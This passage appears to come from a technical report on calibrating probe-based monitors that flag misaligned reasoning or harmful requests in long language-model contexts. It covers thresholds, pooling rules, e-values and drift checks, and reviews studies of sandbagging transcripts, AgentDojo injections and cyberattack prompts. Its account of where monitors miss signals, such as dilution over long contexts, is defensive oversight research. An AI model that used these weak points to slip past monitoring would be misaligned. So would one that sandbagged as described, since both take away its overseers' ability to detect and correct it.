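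2. Collect benign contexts that played no part in training the probe or calibrating the token p-values. Contexts from the token calibration sample would look too typical, because their tokens would be ranked against themselves.
3. Compute the statistic for each context exactly as the monitor will in use.
4. Adjust for length and domain.
5. Rank the new context among the benign ones and compute its p-value with the same rank formula as for tokens.

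Ranking whole contexts accounts for correlation, heavy tails and errors in the token nulls, because all three also affect the benign contexts. It assumes only that a new benign context is exchangeable with those in the sample.

For step 4, the developer can sort contexts into length bands and rank each one within its band. The bands should be narrow because, with independent tokens, the maximum score in a context of 200,000 tokens is about twice as likely to exceed a given threshold as in one of 100,000. Even a band that spans a factor of two therefore has uneven false positive rates. Regression uses the data better than banding does. The developer uses half of the benign contexts to fit how the centre and spread of the statistic depend on log length and domain, then ranks standardised residuals from the other half. The fit includes the spread because it also changes with length. For independent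 normal scores, the standard deviation of the maximum falls from about 0.35 at 1,000 tokens to 0.25 at a million. The regression assumes that the distribution keeps its shape across lengths and domains.

Setting a threshold without regard to domain can concentrate false alarms in one domain. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain injected instructions that an agent should not follow. A monitor that read only the visible text had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. These figures come from only two false alarms, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

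The developer also has to decide what counts as one context. An agent may attempt a task ten times, and if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of benign tasks will trigger at least one. Gao therefore set the threshold using the highest score among the safe attempts at each task.

### How many benign contexts a threshold needs

Suppose the monitor flags any context that scores above the ℓ-th highest of n benign scores. Its actual false positive rate depends on which benign contexts are in the sample. For continuous scores, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of that rate as Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), which has a mean of ℓ/(n + 1). In the table, the brackets after each number of benign contexts contain a 95% interval for the actual rate, calculated from this distribution.

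| Target rate | Correct on average | 95% confidence of meeting the target | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 (0.03% to 3.7%) | 299 (0.01% to 1.2%) | 999 (0.5% to 1.7%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 (0.003% to 0.37%) | 2,995 (0.001% to 0.12%) | 9,999 (0.05% to 0.17%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 (0.0003% to 0.037%) | 29,956 (0.0001% to 0.012%) | 99,999 (0.005% to 0.017%) |

The first two columns of numbers set the threshold at the highest benign score, and the last sets it at the tenth highest. The middle column comes from a formula that Gao shares with Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*. The chance that all n benign contexts fall below the level that a share α of benign contexts exceed is (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this chance to δ or less requires

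n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

and the table uses δ = 0.05. The upper ends in that column lie slightly above the target because the interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% above it.

Requiring extra confidence reduces detection power. With 299 contexts, the average false positive rate is 0.33%, a third of what the developer was willing to accept. In one of Gao's tests, with 372 benign requests and a target false positive rate of 10%, the confidence rule set the threshold at the 28th highest score, while the rule that is correct on average would have used the 37th.

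Thirty thousand contexts of 100,000 tokens each contain three billion tokens, and setting a separate threshold for each domain multiplies that total. The contexts also have to be independent, because thousands of sessions that start from the same task template may add little more information than one. Gao's web-browsing test had 23 independent benign templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% target requires, so the procedure set no threshold.

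None of these intervals allows for a mismatch between the benign sample and later traffic. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 benign cases and a threshold that should have kept false positives below 10%, but the activation probe flagged 14 of 75 new benign cases (18.7%). If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result at least that bad would have been about 0.2%.

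A probe may miss every unsafe case even when its threshold is calibrated correctly. Another of Gao's probes, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the threshold for 5% false positives it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

### When long benign contexts are scarce

*Block resampling* builds artificial long contexts out of shorter ones. The developer cuts benign contexts into blocks of, say, 1,000 tokens, draws blocks at random until they add up to the required length, and computes the statistic. Repeating this thousands of times gives a null distribution. Each block preserves the correlation between nearby tokens, so the method works if correlation fades within a few hundred tokens.

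Block resampling fails if the correlation extends beyond a block. Suppose the scores of every pair of tokens in a real context have a correlation of 0.01. In an artificial context made of 100 blocks from different sources, the shifts in score that each source's tokens share largely cancel, so the sum test's threshold comes out almost ten times too low. The monitor would then flag about 43% of real benign contexts of 100,000 tokens. The max test would be affected much less, but resampling cannot produce a score higher than the highest in the pool. At 100,000 tokens, only about one benign token in two million exceeds the max test's 5% threshold, so the pool must contain several times two million tokens.

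Resampling single tokens is block resampling with a block length of one, and it removes all correlation between scores. If scores k tokens apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ, drawing single tokens from a benign pool gives a threshold for the sum that 29% of benign contexts exceed. Shuffling the tokens within one context cannot set a threshold for the maximum, the sum or HC, because these statistics ignore order and do not change. Shuffling does change a scan statistic, but the resulting threshold is the one for independent noise.

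Donoho and Jin could use shuffling on their leukaemia data because each gene had measurements from 38 patients. Shuffling the patients between the two disease groups removed any difference between the groups. A context has only one score per token, so it has no equivalent of the patients to shuffle, and whole benign contexts are the nearest substitute.

Joining short texts and running the model on the combined text is more realistic, because the activations then reflect the full length. Kramár and colleagues made benign prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens by attaching code repositories to short coding requests. The method assumes that real long contexts resemble such combinations. An agent that has worked on one problem for 900,000 tokens may repeat itself, accumulate errors or stay on one sensitive subject throughout. This could shift its token scores in the same direction, while shifts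 from unrelated documents would average out.

Extreme-value fits can help when a developer has too few benign contexts, but they don't make up for contexts that are too short. The developer fits a generalised Pareto curve to the highest benign context scores and extrapolates to a threshold above the observed scores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly use extreme-value theory to predict the worst result among many future queries from a smaller sample of queries. The later paper fitted its model to 30% of 7,725 paraphrased queries and used the other 70% to stand in for deployment.

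As with token scores, the extrapolation depends heavily on the tail parameter ξ. If the developer fits the curve to the top 50 of 1,000 benign contexts, the threshold for 1 in 10,000 lies twice as far above the cut-off when ξ is 0.2 as when it is 0, and 50 scores are too few to distinguish these values. The fit also assumes that any contexts with still higher scores would be the same kinds of text as the highest-scoring ones in the sample. If one context in 5,000 is a novel about deceit, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the fitted curve will not account for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* similarly assumes that past queries represent future ones.

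### Testing while the model is still writing

A monitor that can stop a model mid-session has to test repeatedly, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated studies that ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level 100 times as data arrived. In 37.6% of the studies, at least one test gave a false positive. The figure would have been over 99% if the tests had been independent, but each test reused most of the earlier data.

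When contexts have a fixed length, the max test needs no correction for being checked repeatedly as the context grows. The running maximum never falls, so if it exceeds the threshold at any point, it still does at the end. The sum test does need a correction, because the running sum can rise above its threshold and fall back. If tokens are independent and the test is checked after every one, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% over 100,000 tokens requires raising the threshold from 1.64 to about 3.1, which cuts the test's power in case C from 94% to little more than half. Checking only eight times (at 1,000 tokens, at each doubling up to 64,000, and at the end) needs a threshold of about 2.4 and keeps the power at about 80%.

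For real text, the developer can account for the repeated checks when calibrating the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues run the monitor over each benign session, record the statistic's highest value, and set the threshold from those maxima. The guarantee then covers the whole session, no matter how the scores depend on one another. The required number of benign sessions is the same as in the table.

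*Anytime-valid* tests keep their false positive rate no matter how often the monitor checks the evidence or when it stops. They usually rely on *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under the null is at most 1, like the payout from a one-unit bet at fair odds. The monitor multiplies successive e-values together, which is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. Under the null, if each e-value averages at most 1 given everything seen before it, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). For a 5% false positive rate, the alarm threshold is therefore 20.

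For example, a monitor could compute a p-value for every 1,000-token segment and multiply a running product by 4 if the p-value is 0.1 or less and by 2/3 otherwise. Under the null, this factor averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. Four segments with p-values of 0.04, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.02 bring the product to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7, and the monitor raises an alarm after the fourth. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold would be 100, so the monitor would continue without raising an alarm.

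A long benign stretch uses up the stake. After 50 benign segments with the expected five low p-values, the product is about 0.00001, and the monitor would need 11 low p-values in a row to raise an alarm. At the start of a session it would need only three. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, deals with this by starting a new small bet at every step. If eₜ is the e-value at step t, the combined total is

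Mₜ = eₜ · (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))), with M₀ = 0.

The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) add up to 1, so the total stake is still one unit and the guarantee holds. In the example, about seven low p-values in a row would now be enough.

Bets are fair only if each segment's p-value is correct given all the earlier segments, and a shift shared by the segments breaks this condition. If the p-values come from sum tests and every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.01, a benign context with a high average will produce one low p-value after another. About 13% of long benign contexts would then eventually trigger an alarm, instead of the nominal 5%. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids these excess false alarms.

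Experiments do not clearly favour e-values over a simple threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues, whose method learns how to bet from labelled sessions, reported more power than a threshold on the raw scores across six datasets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the same method with a single threshold calibrated on whole sequences. The learned method detected more wrong mathematics solutions, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. Each method had more power on one of two datasets of harmful conversations. The anytime-valid version exceeded its intended false positive rate on one of the two models that solved mathematics problems. These monitors mostly scored reasoning steps or conversation turns, so the results are weak evidence for how tests on 100,000 separate tokens would perform.

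### False alarms when misalignment is rare

Suppose a developer monitors a million contexts a day, of which 100 are misaligned in the manner of case A, with three signal tokens at τ = 5 in 100,000 tokens. With independent tokens, the max test gives these daily counts:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
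| 1% | 81 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 61 | about 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, most alarms are false, and this stricter threshold misses more than half of the misaligned contexts. The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that a context is misaligned times the ratio of power to the false positive rate.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes caught too little at a 1% false positive rate to be used alone where false alarms would affect users, but that higher rates are acceptable when an alarm only leads to further analysis. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes using probes this way on internal traffic, as the bottom layer of a system that continues with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated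 investigation and a human response.

If a reviewer in the example clears 98% of the false alarms at the 1% rate and confirms 90% of the true ones, about 200 false and 73 true alarms remain each day. The reviewer may make more errors than usual, because the benign contexts that reach it are the ones that look most like misalignment.

Rare misalignment can also contaminate the calibration data. If the developer takes 100,000 supposedly benign contexts from the same traffic, about ten will be misaligned. Those ten could have the highest scores and push the 1-in-10,000 threshold far too high. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring calibration contexts and remove the misaligned ones. Removing contexts just because they score highly would make the threshold too low.

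### Checking whether the calibration has drifted

If the calibration still holds, the p-values of fresh benign contexts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 mean extra false alarms, while too few mean the threshold has become too strict and the monitor is losing power. Ordinary traffic can stand in for benign contexts in this check at moderate levels. In the example, misaligned contexts add only about 80 alarms to the 10,000 expected at the 1% level.

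The developer should make the check separately for each length band and domain, because errors can cancel in the total. If 90% of contexts are short and have a false positive rate of 0.5%, while the other 10% are long and have a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. A group of 1,000 benign contexts is enough to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, since 20 alarms is about three standard deviations above the expected 10.

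| Pattern in fresh benign contexts | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too many small p-values in long contexts only | The length adjustment is wrong, or artificial long contexts were unlike real ones |
| Too many small p-values in one domain | New subject matter, or a tool whose output the probe scores highly |
| A sudden change everywhere | A new version of the model, probe or system prompt |
| Too many p-values near both 0 and 1 | Context averages vary more than they did in the calibration sample |

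Part of any gap between the observed and nominal false alarm rates may come from the original calibration sample. A threshold set for a 1% rate using 999 benign contexts can have a true rate of 1.7%, even without drift. In 10,000 fresh benign contexts, that would produce about 170 alarms instead of 100.

Drift checks are repeated tests, so a daily check at the 5% level gives about 18 false warnings a year. Farran designed the e-value method above for such repeated testing. It ranks each new observation among all the earlier ones and bets on bins of the ranking where recent observations have concentrated, so it responds to changes but not to a constant calibration error. However, new observations gradually join the comparison group, so the evidence of a change fades if it is not detected soon enough. On synthetic data, the method detected changes about as reliably as the best of seven existing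 methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space. A monitor whose calibration has failed in a single domain could have the same problem, which is another reason to run a separate check for each domain.

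## What comparisons of pooling rules on language models have found

In tests on language models, averaging scores over a long context missed nearly all the harmful requests hidden in it, while some versions of taking the maximum score flagged a large share of benign contexts. Taking the highest average over short windows largely avoided both problems. On short texts, averaging usually did better than taking the maximum. Most of these tests measured detection of harmful requests from users, not of a model's own misaligned reasoning, and none appears to have included higher criticism (HC).

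### The rules in use and the tests they resemble

Probe developers use pooling rules that mostly correspond to familiar statistical tests.

| Pooling rule | How it combines token scores | Closest test | Signal it should suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all of them | Sum test | A slant across much of the context |
| Maximum | Keeps the highest | Max test | A few strong tokens |
| Softmax | Weights each score by its own exponential | Between the sum and the max, depending on temperature | Moderately sparse signals |
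| Attention | Weights each score by a second, learned score | Sum test with learned weights | Kinds of token that mattered in training |
| Moving average | Keeps the highest value of a running average | Scan with fading weights | One run of tokens |
| Maximum of rolling means | Keeps the highest average over a window of fixed length | Scan statistic | One run about as long as the window |
| Top-K windows | Averages the K highest window averages | Top-K average, applied to windows | One long run or several short ones |

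The match with the theory is only approximate, because the pooling rule usually affects training as well. Labels often exist only for whole texts, so developers fit the probe's weights to the pooled score. A probe trained with the mean gives different token scores from one trained with the maximum. A comparison of the two probes therefore reflects both this difference and the direct effect of the pooling rule, but the theory covers only the direct effect.

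### Harmful requests hidden in a million tokens

The most direct evidence on long contexts comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts. They also used short prompts to set each probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then applied the same thresholds to benign prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens and to similarly constructed long attacks. Each long attack was a harmful request placed before, after or among code repositories, so its signal tokens formed one short run.

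| Probe and pooling rule | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Multi-head maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
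| Multi-head maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long contexts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

A *multi-head maximum* computes several learned scores at every token, takes the maximum of each score over the context, and adds the maxima. The maximum of rolling means used windows of only 10 tokens and weighted the tokens within each window by attention.

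In two pairs of rows, the probes differ almost only in their pooling rule. The moving-average probe is a linear probe trained with the mean, and it differs from the mean probe only in how it combines scores after training. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut misses on long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73% and raised false positives on long benign prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. Replacing attention with the maximum after training cut misses from 87.88% to zero and raised false positives from zero to 43.97%.

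Dilution probably explains the misses. This is an inference from the error rates, although Kramár and colleagues also give dilution as a reason for using maxima. A 100-token request makes up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.01% of a 900,000-token one, so it barely moves the mean. Attention can compensate by weighting the request's tokens more heavily, but the weighting needed grows with prompt length. Assuming all other tokens score the same, each request token needs an attention score 2.2 higher than theirs for the request to receive half the total weight in the short prompt, and 9.1 higher in the long one. Training only on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap. The attention probe trained on long contexts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, so it evidently learned to weight the request enough, but its training cost 22 times as much.

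The thresholds for the maxima came from short prompts, so some increase in false positives on long prompts was expected, but it was much smaller than independent tokens would produce. If the short benign prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and tokens were independent, a rule that flagged 0.3% of them would flag about 93% of prompts 900 times as long. The multi-head maximum flagged 7.76%. The same calculation gives over 99% for the maximum of rolling means, which flagged 1.23%. False alarms therefore probably depend more on what a text is about than on chance variation between tokens, and ordinary code repositories seldom contain anything that these probes react to. A long session of legitimate security work could produce many more false alarms.

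The 20-head maximum may also have done poorly by chance. For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation prompts. Designs that used multi-head maxima varied widely between copies, so the 82.14% result may depend as much on which copy was kept as on the pooling rule.

Small differences between the better probes mean little. The published miss rates for probes trained on short prompts are all consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. In a set that size, a 3.03% miss rate would be seven misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The researchers also ran an automated search in which a language model rewrote the probe's code. The search tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones similar to the multi-head maximum. In a resampling test, the maximum of rolling means beat the search's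 best design only 51% of the time, but it beat the plain mean every time.

The comparison also favours rules that need no adjustment for length, because it applies thresholds set on short prompts to long ones. A separate threshold for long prompts would reduce the false alarms from the maxima and might recover some of the attacks that the averages missed. Each rule's best possible performance may therefore be well above what the table shows.

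The same trade-off appeared in conversations that started innocently and became harmful over several turns. The mean missed 63.32% of them and flagged 8.20% of benign conversations about security. The moving average missed only 5.41% of the harmful conversations but flagged 75.41% of the benign ones. The maximum of rolling means missed 26.25% and flagged 11.48%. The moving average gave half its weight to the newest token, which suits runs of only two or three tokens, so it behaved much like a maximum over single tokens.

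### False alarms from technical vocabulary

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) found that probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms on questions about novels that contain the same alarming words as a request for a weapon. In one example, a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for a made-up disease, and an existing probe classified the question as harmful.

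One study looked for requests about biological and chemical weapons in conversations averaging about 3,000 tokens, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The existing probe averages token scores over 16-token windows. Its training gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one striking phrase can dominate. The new training method instead averages the eight highest window scores and adds a *variance penalty*, which discourages uneven window scores in benign conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection slightly worse, perhaps because a harmful conversation can contain evidence in several places.

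The abstract reports that this improved the true positive rate by 35.55% at a 1% false positive rate. The figure is probably in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. The paper also reports a gain of 16.80% on another measure, which is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%, whereas the relative increase would be about 26%. The true positive rates behind the 35.55% appear only in a chart, so this reading is an inference from the other measure.

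The other measure is *log-space AUROC*, the area under the same kind of curve as AUROC but with false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Rates below 1% take up half of that axis, so they count for much more than in the ordinary AUROC. Guessing gives about 2% instead of 50%. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Training method | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
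| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 56.5% | 70.1% |
| Existing window probe | 65.4% | 78.9% |
| Top 8 windows | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| Top 8 windows with variance penalty | 82.2% | 81.7% |

Most of the gain on biological weapons came from averaging the top windows, and the variance penalty added about three points. The gain on chemical weapons was much smaller. All three models improved, although results for Llama varied by one to three points between training runs.

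The first row shows the rule that did well on long prompts in the Gemini tests. Here, how far it fell behind the new method depended on the benign text. When the benign examples were ordinary chats, it scored 93.41% on Llama, close to the new method's 96.00%. When both the harmful and the benign conversations were about biology, it scored 19.58%, compared with 68.29% for the new method, a gap that a developer who tested only against ordinary chats would hardly have seen.

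It is less clear why the new method works. He and colleagues describe it as requiring several windows to support a decision, but their formula allows the windows to overlap. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, and a single extreme token raises all 16 windows that contain it, so the top eight can all come from one token. The top-eight average also applies only during training. In use, the probe takes a moving average of the window scores, and their token-level analysis counts a conversation as detected if the highest value passes the threshold. The improvement may come mainly from better token scores and less from the final pooling rule.

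Two of their other experiments agree better with the theory of pooling. Performance rose when they increased K from 4 to 8 and fell at 16, as one would expect if the extra windows contained mostly noise. Slower moving averages did better, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest value beating 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This suggests that the evidence in these conversations extends over more than a few tokens. Since 0.1 was the lowest weight tested, an even slower average might have worked better.

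To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers put 64 alarming biological terms into 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. AUROC fell for every probe and for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The new method beat the existing window probe by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. Most probes still failed on questions about how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease.

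Combining evidence from several windows could reduce false alarms caused by a stray word, but it cannot prevent them when a benign text is technical throughout. He et al. report that their method gets worse in long professional conversations full of specialist terms. HC would probably have the same problem, and a separate null distribution for specialist text would address the cause more directly than a different pooling rule.

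### Shorter texts favour different rules

On texts of up to 4,000 tokens, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and the mean worked best at detecting high-stakes conversations. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means came close on only one dataset, a medical one. The researchers' explanation is that whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. That would make the signal dense, and theory also favours averaging for dense signals. The medical dataset may have been an exception because a few specific words revealed the stakes.

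Kramár and colleagues found a milder version of this on short public datasets, where the training and test texts came from the same source. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 when they used the maximum in both training and testing. The large differences between pooling rules on cyberattack prompts appeared mainly when prompt length changed.

The maximum also did worse than reading only the last token at detecting whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the maximum had a lower AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.10. They had fitted the probe's direction to last tokens only and then applied it to every token, so many of its scores came from tokens unlike those it was fitted to. As they point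 out, this does not show that a probe trained on all tokens would do worse with the maximum. Averaging slightly lowered AUROC for true answers and slightly raised it for reviews, where the sentiment runs through the whole text, but the gains for reviews were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The best pooling rule can depend on where the evidence is in the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested the mean, attention and the last token on Llama 3.1 8B, with test texts from different sources than the training data. The mean did best for deception, with an AUROC of 0.722, and for high-stakes situations, with 0.774. For sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim), the last token did best, with 0.879, and the mean did worst. The sycophantic and honest replies followed the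 same template and differed mainly in the final word, so even within a single sentence, averaging diluted one informative token with many uninformative ones.

Attention never came first in these tests, although it should be able to learn where the evidence is. Part of the reason may be that training data with few unsafe examples gives the probe little information about which tokens to weight. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe answers from features that measure how similar an activation is to a fixed set of examples. Attention did worse than the mean, and on one of the two datasets the gap was largest on long answers. Giving the rare unsafe answers more weight in training narrowed the gap but did not close it. On ordinary activations, attention and the mean performed about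 equally well, so the result may apply only to these features.

Examples of natural misalignment are likely to be even rarer than unsafe answers. That scarcity gives an advantage to a fixed rule, such as a scan over several window lengths, because it has no learned weights and so needs no examples to train them.

### Reading long transcripts in chunks

Similarly, a language model can judge a whole transcript at once, or it can score separate chunks, which a pooling rule then combines. A model that reads everything at once can still miss a short passage. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of long cyberattack prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. Flash-Lite missed only 11.37% of short attacks.

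In a small experiment on sandbagging, GPT-4.1 mini scored transcripts from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts published by the evaluation group METR. The 553 transcripts were up to 150,000 tokens long, and 293 of them were benign. The model scored each whole transcript from 0 to 100, then scored it again in chunks of 20 messages, and the highest chunk score was kept. The alarm threshold was 50.

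| Behaviour | Share of whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Imitating a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refusing to do the task | about 45% |

Chunking helped only marginally with sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts in which the model reasoned about aspects of the task that it didn't need, or the 17 in which it gave up early. Chunking raised no false alarms on the 293 benign transcripts, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1%.

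The transcripts fitted easily within the whole-transcript monitor's limit of about a million tokens. The monitor plausibly missed the behaviour because it was concentrated in a few turns and the rest of the transcript diluted it, but the experiment did not measure this. Prompts had also told the models to show most of these behaviours. GPT-4.1 mini is now an old model, and a stronger monitor might gain less from chunking.

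Like a scan with non-overlapping windows, taking the highest chunk score can miss evidence scattered across chunks. If three suspicious bank transfers fall into three different chunks, each chunk may look harmless. Reading the whole transcript as well, or combining the moderately high chunk scores, could help.

### From harmful requests to a model's own reasoning

Probes may detect misaligned reasoning less well than the long-context results from Gemini suggest. A user who wants help with a cyberattack usually has to ask for it explicitly, and experts wrote and labelled the harmful requests used in the test. A model that is working out how to hide something may produce a much weaker signal, or one absent from the probe's training data. However, the short attacks were not easy to detect either, since the probes missed between 8% and 15% of them even without padding.

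The signal is also arranged differently. Each long attack contained one inserted request, which is the arrangement a scan suits best. None of the long tests contained 150 faint signal tokens scattered through a context, as in case B, or a slight slant across thousands of tokens, as in case C. The mean's failure on the long attacks is therefore little evidence of whether it could detect a slant. The Gemini probes also read only the input, so their scores are no direct evidence of how a model's own reasoning would look over a long session.

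The deception and sycophancy results from Bajwa and Poesio concern the model's behaviour, but the texts were very short, with a median of six tokens for the probe to score in the deception training examples. The researchers also either instructed the model to deceive or wrote the replies themselves, so the model had not developed a hidden aim of its own. The MALT transcripts are much longer, but the monitor read only the text, not the model's activations.

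### The missing test of higher criticism

No published work appears to have tested HC on probe scores. It is not among the 13 probe variants in the Gemini comparison, the six pooling rules that McKenzie and colleagues tried, or the probes that He and colleagues compared. The evidence that HC helps with language-model tokens comes from watermark detection, where the null distribution is known exactly.

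The existing long-context tests would give HC little chance to show an advantage. For example, a request might take up 100 consecutive tokens, each with a shift of 2, in a context of 900,000 tokens. With independent normal scores, those tokens raise the number of scores above any cut-off by less than half a standard deviation, so HC on single tokens would almost always miss them. A scan should easily do better, because a 100-token window that fits the request has a score of 20, or about 7 if scores k tokens apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ.

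A fair test of HC would need contexts with many brief signals spread through them, as when a model keeps returning to a hidden aim. To separate the effect of the pooling rule from that of training, researchers could train one probe on labelled tokens, save its scores on long benign and misaligned sessions, and apply every rule to those scores. They would then set each rule's threshold on whole benign sessions of similar length and subject, at the same false positive rate. The main difficulty is collecting enough long sessions in which misaligned reasoning arose naturally, since applying HC, Berk–Jones or a scan to saved scores takes very little computation.

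## From a flagged context to the tokens responsible

When a monitor flags a context of 100,000 tokens, someone has to find the tokens responsible. This is often harder than flagging the context, because a test can combine weak evidence from many tokens without identifying which ones carry the signal. In case B, about 47 tokens score above 3.5, compared with about 23 in a benign context. The excess is clear, but about half of the 47 tokens are benign, and their scores don't reliably distinguish them from the rest.

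### Why locating is harder than detecting

The probability that a particular token is a signal token depends on its score and on how rare signal tokens are. With normal scores, the odds for a token that scores x are

ε/(1 − ε) · exp(τx − τ²/2).

In case B, a token that scores 2.5, the average for signal tokens, has only a 3% chance of being a signal token. The chance is 29% at a score of exactly 3.5 and 50% at 3.85. Only about 13 of the 150 signal tokens score 3.85 or higher.

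Most signal tokens stand out only if the odds at x = τ exceed 1, which requires τ to be above √(2 log(1/ε)), or r above β. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) calls the region between the detection boundary and this line "Not Recoverable but Detectable". In that region, a good test almost always detects the signal in long enough contexts, but any method of picking out tokens makes about as many errors (missed signal tokens plus benign tokens picked by mistake) as there are signal tokens, so it does little better than picking no tokens at all.

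Identifying every signal token without error is harder still, because the lowest-scoring signal token must outscore every benign token. This requires a shift of about √(2 log N) + √(2 log m). In *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, Gao and Stoev (2018) proved that no cut-off, even one chosen from the data, can identify them all when the shift is smaller, and that this limit also holds under many kinds of correlation between scores.

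| Case | Actual τ | τ needed to detect | τ needed to name most | τ needed to name all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 signal tokens | 5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| B: 150 signal tokens | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| C: 2,000 signal tokens | 0.5 | 0.16 | 2.8 | 8.7 |

Only in case A can a monitor expect to point to most of the tokens responsible.

### Choosing which tokens to show

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of listed tokens that are benign. The developer chooses a limit q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

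p(k) ≤ q · k/N.

The procedure then lists the k tokens with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most q. Rank p-values computed from the same benign sample are not independent, but Bates and colleagues proved that they are positively dependent in a way that preserves this bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result. The result covers the dependence that comes from sharing the sample, but not every correlation between neighbouring tokens.

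Another cut-off is the score at which the higher criticism (HC) statistic peaks. For selection, Donoho and Jin change the statistic's denominator to √((i/N)(1 − i/N)), using the observed share of small p-values instead of the expected share. The tokens that score above the cut-off together give the strongest evidence against the null, but the method does not guarantee any limit on how many of them are benign.

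The table compares the lists a reviewer would expect to see in case B. The last column gives the number of benign tokens on the list plus the number of signal tokens missing from it.

| Rule | Cut-off | Tokens shown | Benign tokens among them | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List nothing | – | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 4.45 | about 4 | 0.4 | 147 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 20% | 4.1 | about 10 | 2 | 144 |
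| Even odds of being a signal token | 3.85 | about 19 | 6 | 143 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 50% | 3.5 | about 47 | 23 | 149 |
| HC cut-off | 3.3 | about 80 | 48 | 166 |

The best cut-off makes 143 errors, hardly fewer than listing no tokens, as the theory predicts. The HC list contains more signal tokens than any other, but 60% of it is benign. Its length would also vary a lot between contexts, because the HC statistic is nearly flat around its peak. Any cut-off from 3.0 to 3.6 gives an expected HC statistic within about 5% of the maximum, but the length of the list ranges from 180 tokens at 3.0 to 36 at 3.6.

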